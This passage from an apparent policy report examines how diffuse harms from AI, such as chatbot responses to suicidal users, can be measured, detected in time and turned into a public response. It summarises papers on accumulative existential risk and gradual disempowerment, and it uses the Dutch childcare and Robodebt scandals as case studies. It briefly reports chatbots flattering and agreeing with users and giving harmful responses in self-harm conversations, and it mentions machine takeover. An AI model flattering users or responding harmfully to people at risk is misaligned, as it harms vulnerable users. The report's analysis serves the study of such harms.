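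To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to such users. They assumed that 60 percent of responses were bad until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, after OpenAI updated its model.

Based on the yearly totals of these figures, exposure rose from 4 million to 12 million conversations, and bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew even though the rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33 bad responses per conversation.

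Mengesha and colleagues sort such results into four classes, a simpler scheme than the six phases that Abraham and colleagues use:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too small or too uncertain, the result is *unclassifiable*. Self-harm is classified as mitigating, a label that is a little misleading because the harm's total grew by two thirds.

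Because the estimates are rough, a computer draws thousands of random values around each one and classifies every draw. For self-harm, the researchers guessed that the true harm was between half and twice their estimate, and that their exposure estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The final weights were 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

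The 58.6 percent weight for mitigating is adjusted for how certain the direction is, so it is not the chance that the rate fell. By the published formula, about 82 percent of the draws are mitigating and 14 percent are escalating. The method subtracts the second number from the first to measure certainty about the direction, and moves the remaining weight, about a third, to unclassifiable. The weights also depend heavily on the researchers' guesses about uncertainty, for which they offer no formal model. If the uncertainty factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, the weight for mitigating would fall to about 39 percent, and unclassifiable would lead at 49 percent.

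### One company's figures for every chatbot

The weakest assumption is that every chatbot's users and responses resemble ChatGPT's. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the assumption matters more as ChatGPT's market share shrinks. Character-based companion apps are especially worrying because they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

An error here might not change the direction of the trend. If ChatGPT improved as OpenAI's tests suggest but every other chatbot stayed at 60 percent, the overall rate for 2025 would be roughly 43 percent instead of 33, which is still a fall. Errors in the number of users affect the rate even less, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so the same error affects both exposure and harm and cancels out. The rate depends most on whether the 60, 20 and 8 percent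 figures are right.

There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the rates in ordinary conversations may be lower. It published no results for models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the figure for early 2024 is a guess. The 0.15 percent figure dates from October 2025, and applying it to both years assumes that people were equally likely to bring up suicide throughout. If they became more willing to bring it up as they came to trust chatbots, exposure grew even faster than estimated.

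Yearly totals also hide changes within each year. Repeating the calculation month by month gives roughly 130,000 bad responses in January 2024, more than 600,000 in July 2025, and about 130,000 again in December 2025. On the researchers' own assumptions, the harm rose steeply and fell back to where it started, although the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. They concede that their method treats a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change. Quarterly estimates would help if companies published data often enough to support them.

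The method works better with better data. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues had official crash reports, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while they estimated that the miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles, and the "mitigating" category received a weight of 91 percent. They found the trend unclassifiable in three other cases: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. The cyberattacks and scams had no usable measure of exposure because criminals don't announce their attempts and victims rarely notice the failed ones. Finding a trend unclassifiable is still useful, since governments can learn from it which data to collect.

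### Missed harms and false alarms

Anyone who turns reports into warnings has to decide how much evidence to require. A lower threshold catches more real harms and catches them sooner, but produces more false alarms. If a regulator screens 1,000 combinations of a product and a problem, and 20 are real harms, any warning about the other 980 is a false alarm.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
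| Real harms found | 18 | 10 |
| Real harms missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16% | 50% |

The better threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Five or six false alarms for each real harm are acceptable if a specialist then spends an afternoon reading 30 reports, but not if the regulator takes the product off the market. It therefore makes sense to screen with a low threshold and demand much stronger evidence before acting. But the threshold can't be too low, because too many false alarms, as the European Medicines Agency warns, use up the time staff need for the real ones.

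A regulator can reduce false alarms by requiring either a higher ratio or more reports, and the choice matters especially for diffuse harm. The European Medicines Agency prefers requiring more reports, because a high ratio threshold misses any harm that raises a risk only modestly. Suppose delusions make up 1.2 percent of the reports about one assistant and 1.0 percent of those about the others. A rule that requires a ratio of 2 will never flag this difference, even with a million reports. A rule that only requires the confidence interval to lie above 1 will typically flag it once there are about 11,400 reports about that assistant and six times as many about the others.

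A threshold can't help detect a harm that nobody has thought to count. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method won't identify new ways AI causes harm, because an analyst has to name the harm in the monitoring question. A broad reporting system like the one Bommasani and colleagues recommend could reveal such harms, but only if somebody reads the reports without a fixed list of categories, as the Google researchers did with complaints on Reddit. Analysts could then write monitoring questions about the new harms.

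## How early a warning has to come

Waiting for more reports makes a warning more reliable, but more people are usually exposed to the harm in the meantime. A warning is early enough if it leaves time to respond before the harm becomes too large or too entrenched to reverse.

### The cost of a year's delay

If exposure doubles every *D* months, then during a lag of *L* months it grows by this factor:

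growth = 2^(L/D)

By Mengesha and colleagues' estimate, weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. That is a sevenfold rise in 23 months, so each doubling took about 8.1 months. For a lag of one year:

2^(12/8.1) ≈ 2.8

If the harm rate stays the same, a harm that affected 10,000 people a year when it first became common enough to matter would affect 28,000 a year by the time anyone recognised it.

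The estimate of users is rough and may double-count people who use two chatbots, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the true figure for December 2025 were a fifth lower, exposure would still grow 2.5-fold in a year. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide grew from 140 million to about 850 million over the same period, doubling roughly every nine months.

At the American growth rate, the delays involved in some real methods of detection would have very different consequences:

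| Delay | Example | Growth in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | The experiment on hidden political persuasion, from first enrolment to paper | 1.5 times |
| 18 months | California's yearly counts of crisis referrals, at their slowest | 4.7 times |
| 33 months | From ChatGPT's release to the first payroll estimate of young workers' lost jobs | 17 times |

Growth can't continue at this rate for long, because the 243 million users already equal about 70 percent of the American population and would pass 100 percent within four months at the same pace. But if a harm began in early 2024 and took two years to detect, most of the population would already have been exposed by then, and few non-users would remain for comparison.

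The number of users can also be a poor measure of exposure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, make this point in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. For a harm such as the loss of a professional skill, hours of use matter more than the number of users, and the two may double at different rates.

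### How much time is left to respond

Suppose a harm can grow to *M* times its starting size before it becomes too large to reverse. The time available for both detection and response is then:

time available = D × log₂(M)

If the harm starts at 10,000 people a year and society could still cope with 100,000, *M* is 10. If the harm doubles every 8.1 months, it reaches that limit in about 27 months. If detection takes 18 of them, nine are left for the response. That is enough time for a company to change a chatbot, but probably not for a legislature to change the law. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, 42 months later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that it took decades to bring in measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

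By the same formula, a safeguard that halves the harm rate offsets only one doubling of use, so total harm returns to its previous level after about eight months.

Some harms become hard to reverse while they are still fairly small. If doctors lose skill because they rely on AI software, they may recover it when the software is switched off. But if a hospital has stopped teaching new doctors to work without it, recovery could take years. Bernardi and colleagues give a larger example, in which mass job losses could cause political instability that would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

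### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

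Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, rather than try harder to predict the future. If two schools discover the same problem with AI tutors on the same day, the one that kept its teachers during a year's trial can go back, but the one that dismissed half its teachers can't.

The *evidence dilemma* is a more recent version. It comes from a series of reports that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), explains that AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used sudden leaps in what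 AI can do to illustrate the danger of waiting. The 2026 wording doesn't mention leaps and applies just as well to a harm that builds up slowly.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing updates between editions because an annual report was too slow. More frequent updates get existing evidence to governments sooner, but they don't help researchers produce new evidence any faster.

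### Acting on precursors

One option is to act on *precursors*, before anyone has proved harm. A precursor is a measurable change that tends to come before a harm, such as a new model flattering users more than the previous one did. A company could hold that model back without waiting to see whether anyone became ill. Some existing safety frameworks have a similar structure. According to the 2025 edition of the report, some trigger specific safeguards when there is new evidence of a risk, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

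Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments will systematically neglect certain risks if they demand too much evidence. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect industry. Both cases show the harm waiting can do, but in both the early suspicion was correct. To know how often early action is worthwhile, one would also need to look at suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

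This approach works if the precursor predicts harm reasonably well and a needless precaution costs little. Suppose that holding back a model costs $1 million in lost benefits, while releasing a harmful one does $10 million of damage. Holding it back is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 10 percent. If nobody would notice the harm for another year, raising the damage to $28 million, a chance of about 4 percent is enough.

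Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for catastrophic AI risks, because there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the probabilities. Their objection is strong against a precise figure for the chance of human extinction, but weaker against an estimate of the risk from a flattering chatbot, because companies frequently release new models and could check how often more flattery led to worse outcomes.

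### Gathering evidence first

Rules made too early can also do harm. A law that required every chatbot to interrupt long conversations with a warning might drive lonely users to less careful products, and it could stay in force for years after researchers had shown this effect. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal democracy to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

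In the meantime, they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, by funding research into how people actually use and misuse AI, requiring companies to monitor and disclose more, and telling researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful. They would also judge every AI policy partly by how much people would learn from it.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they worry more about delay. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate risks, and they list 15 ways to do this. They judge that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more. So there is a fair amount of agreement about rules that produce evidence. It is harder to decide whether to restrict a product while the evidence is coming in.

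Waiting makes sense only if the evidence will arrive while the harm is still reversible. Public data are currently rarely good enough to provide it in time. Mengesha and colleagues concede that it would be hard to match the available data to the period of a single policy, let alone use them to anticipate what governments should do. The case for waiting is strongest when somebody already measures the outcome and the harm fades once people stop using the product. AI-assisted colonoscopy might meet both conditions, but slow changes in a child's friendships probably meet neither.

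### Building resilience

If warnings will often be late, it makes sense to prepare for late warnings. Bernardi and colleagues define *adaptation* as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which systems exist or how widely they spread. They divide it into three kinds, and one of their examples is the risk that institutions hand over too many important decisions to AI:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely. A government could limit automation in high-stakes jobs until the systems have proved trustworthy.
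- *Defence* makes it less likely that the use leads to harm. An institution could require a person to approve important decisions, and audit them before acting on them.
- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards. Agencies could remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, and institutions could share incident reports to piece together scattered failures.

Adaptation is a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define *resilience* as a society's capacity to keep doing this. Because the cycle begins with identifying a risk, most adaptation depends on detection. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that AI's role in causing harm is often far more indirect and diffuse than that of smoking.

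Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" more broadly, to include general strengths that would help whatever AI turns out to do. They recommend protecting the free press and fair labour markets, and building technical expertise in government. They call these "no regret" policies because they would be worth having even if their own view of AI is wrong. Such policies can help with harms that nobody has detected. For example, a health service with short waiting lists would treat people whom a chatbot had made more depressed, even if no doctor suspected the chatbot.

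General resilience has limits, though. Treating depressed people doesn't stop the chatbot from making more people depressed, and the waiting list will grow if use keeps doubling. General resilience also helps only as long as the press, the health service and the civil service keep working despite the harm.

### When the harm weakens the response

People can act on a precursor, gather evidence or repair damage only if they can still notice and correct problems. More seriously, many small changes could gradually take this ability away. For example, if a harm doubled while the share of cases that people report fell by half, the number of reports would stay the same. That share might fall if local newspapers closed, or if people increasingly asked a chatbot whether anything was wrong.

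The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed this worry into an argument about *existential risk*, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. Most writing on the subject imagines one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an *accumulative* route instead:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as manipulation, job losses, surveillance and cyberattacks.
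2. The disruptions spread along particular links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. They make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to organise in an emergency.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption does more damage.
5. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

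Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, financial markets crash, and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate because years of fabricated media have destroyed trust, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, so such a collapse might not be permanent. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that accumulated harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They note that Kasirzadeh's account still depends heavily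 on attackers, whereas they worry about ordinary companies and governments pursuing their own interests.

Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to catch the build-up in time. Each would watch one sector and share its data with the others, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But the paper leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which signals would show that society was approaching one. Without those answers, the bodies wouldn't know when to raise the alarm.

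### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no attack and no collapse. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
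3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to secure their own survival.

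Countries that live off oil illustrate the second and third steps. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to have similar incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice they were losing control of the economy, because it could be growing fast at the same time. Even if people noticed and tried to stop it, companies that profited from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Some remedies would also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on employers but more on the state.

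Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem with indicators such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. These would cover whole institutions, unlike counts of conversations in which a chatbot might distort one person's judgement. They don't know what level of any indicator would be dangerous. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they believe it is still possible to intervene.

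### Would people really stand by?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes problems worse and neglect *negative feedback*, in which a problem provokes a social reaction that reduces it. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. A loss of control also need not happen everywhere at once, because the EU's protections for workers might absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere.

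Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A widespread belief that powerful AI is about to arrive could likewise provoke a reaction strong enough to change or stop its development. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

The complaint that these mechanisms are underspecified is fair. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds more broadly that writers on catastrophic AI risk rarely set out concrete steps from today's systems to disaster. But Jedlička overstates how passive the public is in the two accounts. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but argue that a state with advanced AI could predict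 unrest and shut it down. Jedlička disagrees with both accounts about whether resistance would be strong enough, and none of the three papers estimates how strong it would be.

Jedlička makes large concessions too. Machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Societies have often corrected themselves, but because we survived, we may overestimate how reliably they do so, and past success is no guarantee against a technology that could outthink us. Jedlička even accepts that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

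A backlash can be an early warning of diffuse harm, but it will also miss many quiet harms and raise false alarms about others. The textile workers could see the machines that threatened their wages, but someone who likes a chatbot's advice has no reason to protest while their judgement slowly gets worse. People may also protest about harm that AI didn't cause. Jedlička observes that when a company lays off staff, whether AI was responsible matters less politically than whether the public thinks it was.

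Researchers could test part of this disagreement by timing how long institutions take to correct their mistakes. If a benefits office took four months on average to reverse a wrong decision before it adopted AI and nine months two years later, while similar offices without AI still took four, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. If the time fell as staff and claimants learned to challenge the system, that would support Jedlička. Correction times would show whether people can still overrule AI, whereas most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose would track how much influence it has gained.

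## How a recognised pattern gains a public response

People can recognise a harm early and still do nothing about it. In March 2017 a member of an Australian tribunal ruled that the government could not lawfully calculate a welfare debt by averaging a person's yearly income. The government kept doing so until November 2019. Before anyone acts on a known harm, the people affected usually have to complain, win public attention and organise, and an institution with enough power has to take up their case.

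### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, describe three steps that turn an injury into a dispute:

- *Naming*: a person realises that an experience has injured them.
- *Blaming*: the person holds somebody else responsible and believes that something could be done.
- *Claiming*: the person tells whoever is responsible and asks for a remedy. A refusal, or a delay that feels like one, makes it a dispute.

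Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a recognised disease, and grounds for compensation, only when they began to see their condition as a problem.

Most injuries never become disputes, and most of these drop out at an early stage. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain about it. Someone who realises that a chatbot has misled them may decide that they were foolish to trust a machine, and so not complain.

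Hearing about one person's claim can prompt others to come forward. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme about a woman who had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories. But courts can split a shared grievance into separate ones. The victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to make it safer, but a court typically awards each of them money instead.

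Felstiner and colleagues admit that injuries people haven't noticed are hard to study, because asking about symptoms can change what people notice. They suggest a method for cases where the rate of harm is known. If 30 percent of people exposed to radiation will develop cancer and only 10 percent know that they are ill, researchers can compare the schooling of that 10 percent with everyone else's. Nobody knows the rate for most harms from chatbots. The three steps also begin with the victim, but researchers can find a harm that no victim has named, as they did with the health scores that underestimated how ill Black patients were.

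### Competing for attention

A claim that affects many people usually needs public attention too. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats attention as a scarce resource. Each place where people discuss public problems, such as a newspaper or a parliament, has a limited "carrying capacity", so problems compete for space and need sustained drama to keep it. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, which applies this model to blogs, explains that campaigners must keep finding new ways to use current events because audiences tire of repetition. Blogs added much more space, but bloggers still had to compete for coverage in the mainstream media. A harm that continues at the same rate every month is at a disadvantage because there is rarely anything new to report.

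Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to a problem typically passes through five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. The public suddenly discovers it and is confident of solving it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
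4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored.
5. The problem returns to the public's attention only now and then, but the agencies and programmes set up to deal with it usually survive.

Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and is not exciting in itself. Many diffuse harms from AI fit this description. If a chatbot makes one user in a hundred lonelier, the other 99 have little reason to give up a feature they like.

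Downs relied on observation rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting the 2,071 times the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where the periods before and after the peak could be compared, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. This supports Downs's point that institutions set up in response to a problem remain after the public loses interest in it.

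The evidence is weaker than the average suggests, because the periods before and after a peak differ in length. Based on the published counts, transport had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak in the 1960s and about 1.8 a year afterwards. The measure also does not show whether the new agencies solved anything. Even so, brief public attention can be valuable if campaigners use it to set up something permanent, such as a yearly survey or an office that collects complaints.

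### Waiting for a striking event

Sometimes a single event puts a neglected problem on the agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) gives the example of the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Outrage at the visible damage ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over a law on oil spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects were much harder to see, changed less in a debate that was already polarised.

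Birkland defines a potential *focusing event* as one that is sudden and relatively rare, causes or threatens harm concentrated in one place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Diffuse harm usually meets no part of this definition except causing or threatening harm. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) argue in *During Disaster* that even Covid doesn't qualify. It dominated politics, but experts had expected a pandemic, and it spread across the world over months. Health problems more often reach the agenda through *indicators*, meaning statistics that gradually get worse. When the numbers rise very fast, as with Ebola in 2014, they can have much the same effect as a sudden event.

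A shocking event also does not guarantee action. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but do not often lead to new policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) likewise finds that some groups try to expand an issue after an event while others try to contain it. A single event tends not to be enough, and change is more likely when experience of a problem has built up over time.

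Birkland calls these events "potential focusing events" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract. This makes the theory better at explaining past changes than at predicting new ones. A researcher who classifies events as focusing based on what followed them will always find that focusing events matter.

### Organising, and finding someone who can act

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group can lose a political fight to a small one even when the large group has more at stake. Suppose a product costs 100,000 users $50 each, or $5 million in total. A campaign to change it would cost $500,000, and the change would cost the company $3 million. The users as a group should pay for the campaign. But no single user would spend $500,000 to save $50, and each would benefit from a successful campaign without contributing.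 The company has less to lose, but it can pay for its own defence without persuading 100,000 people to contribute.

Olson expected large groups to organise mainly when members received something extra for joining, such as insurance, or when someone could compel them. But people join causes out of conviction more often than he expected, as many did when the environmental movement grew soon after his book appeared. The law can also create a small group with a large stake. A lawyer who can sue on behalf of all the users in the example and keep a quarter of the $5 million stands to gain $1.25 million from a case that costs $500,000. This works only if a court accepts that the users' cases are similar enough to hear together, which is easier to show when every user was charged the same $50 than when 100,000 users suffered distress in different ways.

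An organised group still needs an institution with the legal power to stop the harm, and with enough staff and information to use that power. An ombudsman may be able to investigate but not give orders, and a court may be able to rule only on the case in front of it. Sometimes the institution that could stop the harm is the one that caused it. Legislators sometimes create new powers after a harm draws public attention, as Congress did when it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in response to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

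### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, combine several of these ideas in the concept of a *creeping crisis*. An ordinary crisis, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, begins suddenly and has a fairly clear end. A creeping crisis has neither a clear beginning nor a clear end. They define it by four features:

- It threatens values that a society widely shares, or systems that people need to live, and the threat develops over time and space.
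- *Precursor events* foreshadow it.
- The amount of political and public attention varies.
- The authorities deal with it only partly or inadequately.

Antibiotic resistance has built up over many years, but it appears as separate outbreaks of superbugs in hospitals. A hospital can deal with its own outbreak successfully, after which attention fades and the resistance continues to grow. AIDS killed many Americans in the early 1980s while politicians hardly mentioned it. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

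Boin and colleagues also explain that a society may recognise a threat but decide to live with it because too many people depend on whatever causes it. They mention cheap antibiotics and big data, and chatbots would be an equally good example. Politicians may also hold back because they have no solution or fear that intervening would draw attention to their earlier neglect.

It is doubtful that anyone can identify a creeping crisis before it erupts. An event is a precursor only if something worse follows, and a response can often be judged inadequate only afterwards. Studying only the cases that turned out badly, such as tobacco and fossil fuels, leaves out the early warnings that came to nothing. Boin and colleagues list early identification as an open question and ask for indicators of escalation. A fair test would be to publish a list of supposed creeping crises now, with the events expected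 to follow each one, and check it in ten years.

The concept also covers only some diffuse harms. A harm can continue at the same rate for decades without ever becoming a crisis, so people who wait for a crisis may never respond to it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two scandals over automated welfare systems show how these steps work. In the Netherlands, the tax office paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and later checked whether they had been entitled to the money. Until 2019, it often reclaimed the full amount over a small mistake. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to pay a few hundred euros of their own share could have to return all €10,000. Staff labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom lost their homes.

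The tax office used a self-learning model that scored applications for risk and passed the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that from March 2016 to October 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The software was only part of the problem, because the ruinous repayments came from a harsh reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld for years, and fraud investigators picked out some groups of parents without the model.

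One such group helped to expose the scandal. In 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency, saw that the families had the same problem and took up their cases. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the cases of 232 of the families and advised the tax office to apologise and pay compensation. A senior lawyer at the tax office had given similar advice that March. The office followed neither recommendation at the time.

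The Ombudsman could not force it to. Over the next two years the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster RTL and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents and showed that the problem went far beyond Eindhoven. In October 2019 the administrative court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law. That December, parents who had asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. These pages gave the media a striking image of a problem that was mostly paperwork, and the responsible junior minister resigned the same month.

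A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. Within days the government promised each victim at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the same four parties formed the next one. Many parents then waited years for officials to assess their losses, because no database holds a value for losses such as a home or a marriage.

### Robodebt

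Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the income people reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with the yearly income their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips to explain why, the system divided the yearly income equally across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

This goes wrong whenever someone's income varies. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and then claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. The system spreads the A$13,000 over the whole year and assumes that the student earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the false debt is:

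(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 fortnights = A$2,600

Lawyers in the government's social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. After trials in 2015, the government automated the scheme in 2016 and was soon sending up to 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year. By the end of 2016, people were complaining in large numbers. Volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, where recipients could publish their stories. People who had assumed they had made a mistake learned from these stories that many others had the same problem.

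Terry Carney, the tribunal member who ruled against averaging in March 2017, made several similar decisions that year. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. Newspapers reported the suicide of a young man whom debt collectors had pursued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and, in April 2017, recommended clearer letters and better support but did not find the scheme unlawful, and it continued.

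Legal action eventually stopped it. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged the debt of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton. The government recalculated the debt as zero, so the court did not need to rule on averaging. The lawyers then brought a second case for another recipient, Deanna Amato. In November 2019, with a class action also under way, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for Amato's debt.

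In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people and to pay A$112 million to settle the class action. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then investigated who had known what. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "crude and cruel", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

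### How well the theories fit

In both countries naming was easy, because a letter demanding thousands of dollars or euros is hard to overlook. People had more trouble blaming the government, because it told them in the letters that they were the ones at fault and put the burden of proof on them. The Australian government also handled the first court case in the way Felstiner and colleagues describe, settling one person's dispute and leaving the shared cause in place.

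Olson's theory explains why most victims didn't organise, but a public response didn't require all of them to. In the Netherlands, the first organiser had an unusually large personal stake. In Australia, public money paid for the test cases, and a law firm could hope to earn fees from the class action. A funder who wants to make a response to diffuse harm more likely could therefore start by paying a few lawyers and researchers to look for shared causes, which is cheaper than trying to mobilise every victim.

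Focusing events explain less. A widely reported death did not stop Robodebt. The blacked-out files mattered in the Netherlands, but only after two years of work by journalists and politicians who knew what the pages meant. Both cases fit the finding that single events rarely make change possible unless experience of the problem has already built up.

Both scandals match the four features of a creeping crisis, but the label adds little here. The governments failed to act because they were causing the harm themselves, they believed voters wanted them to be tough on fraud, and admitting the error would have been expensive. The reason was not that the threat was slow or hard to see, since their own lawyers had warned them.

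Australia ended income averaging almost three years after the first wave of public complaints, and the Netherlands made a general offer of compensation more than three years after the Ombudsman's report. Diffuse harm from a chatbot would often be harder to pursue. Robodebt's victims had letters, exact sums and the same fault in each calculation, so once the government agreed to repay them, it could work out most refunds from its own records. People whom a chatbot has made slightly more isolated have no comparable evidence. However, a company can change a chatbot in days, and may do so to avoid bad publicity long before a court could force it to.

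### What usually follows AI incidents

Both scandals ended in large payments, so they are poor guides to what normally happens. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the aftermath of all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged news reports that contain an official response from the organisation that built or used the system. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents.

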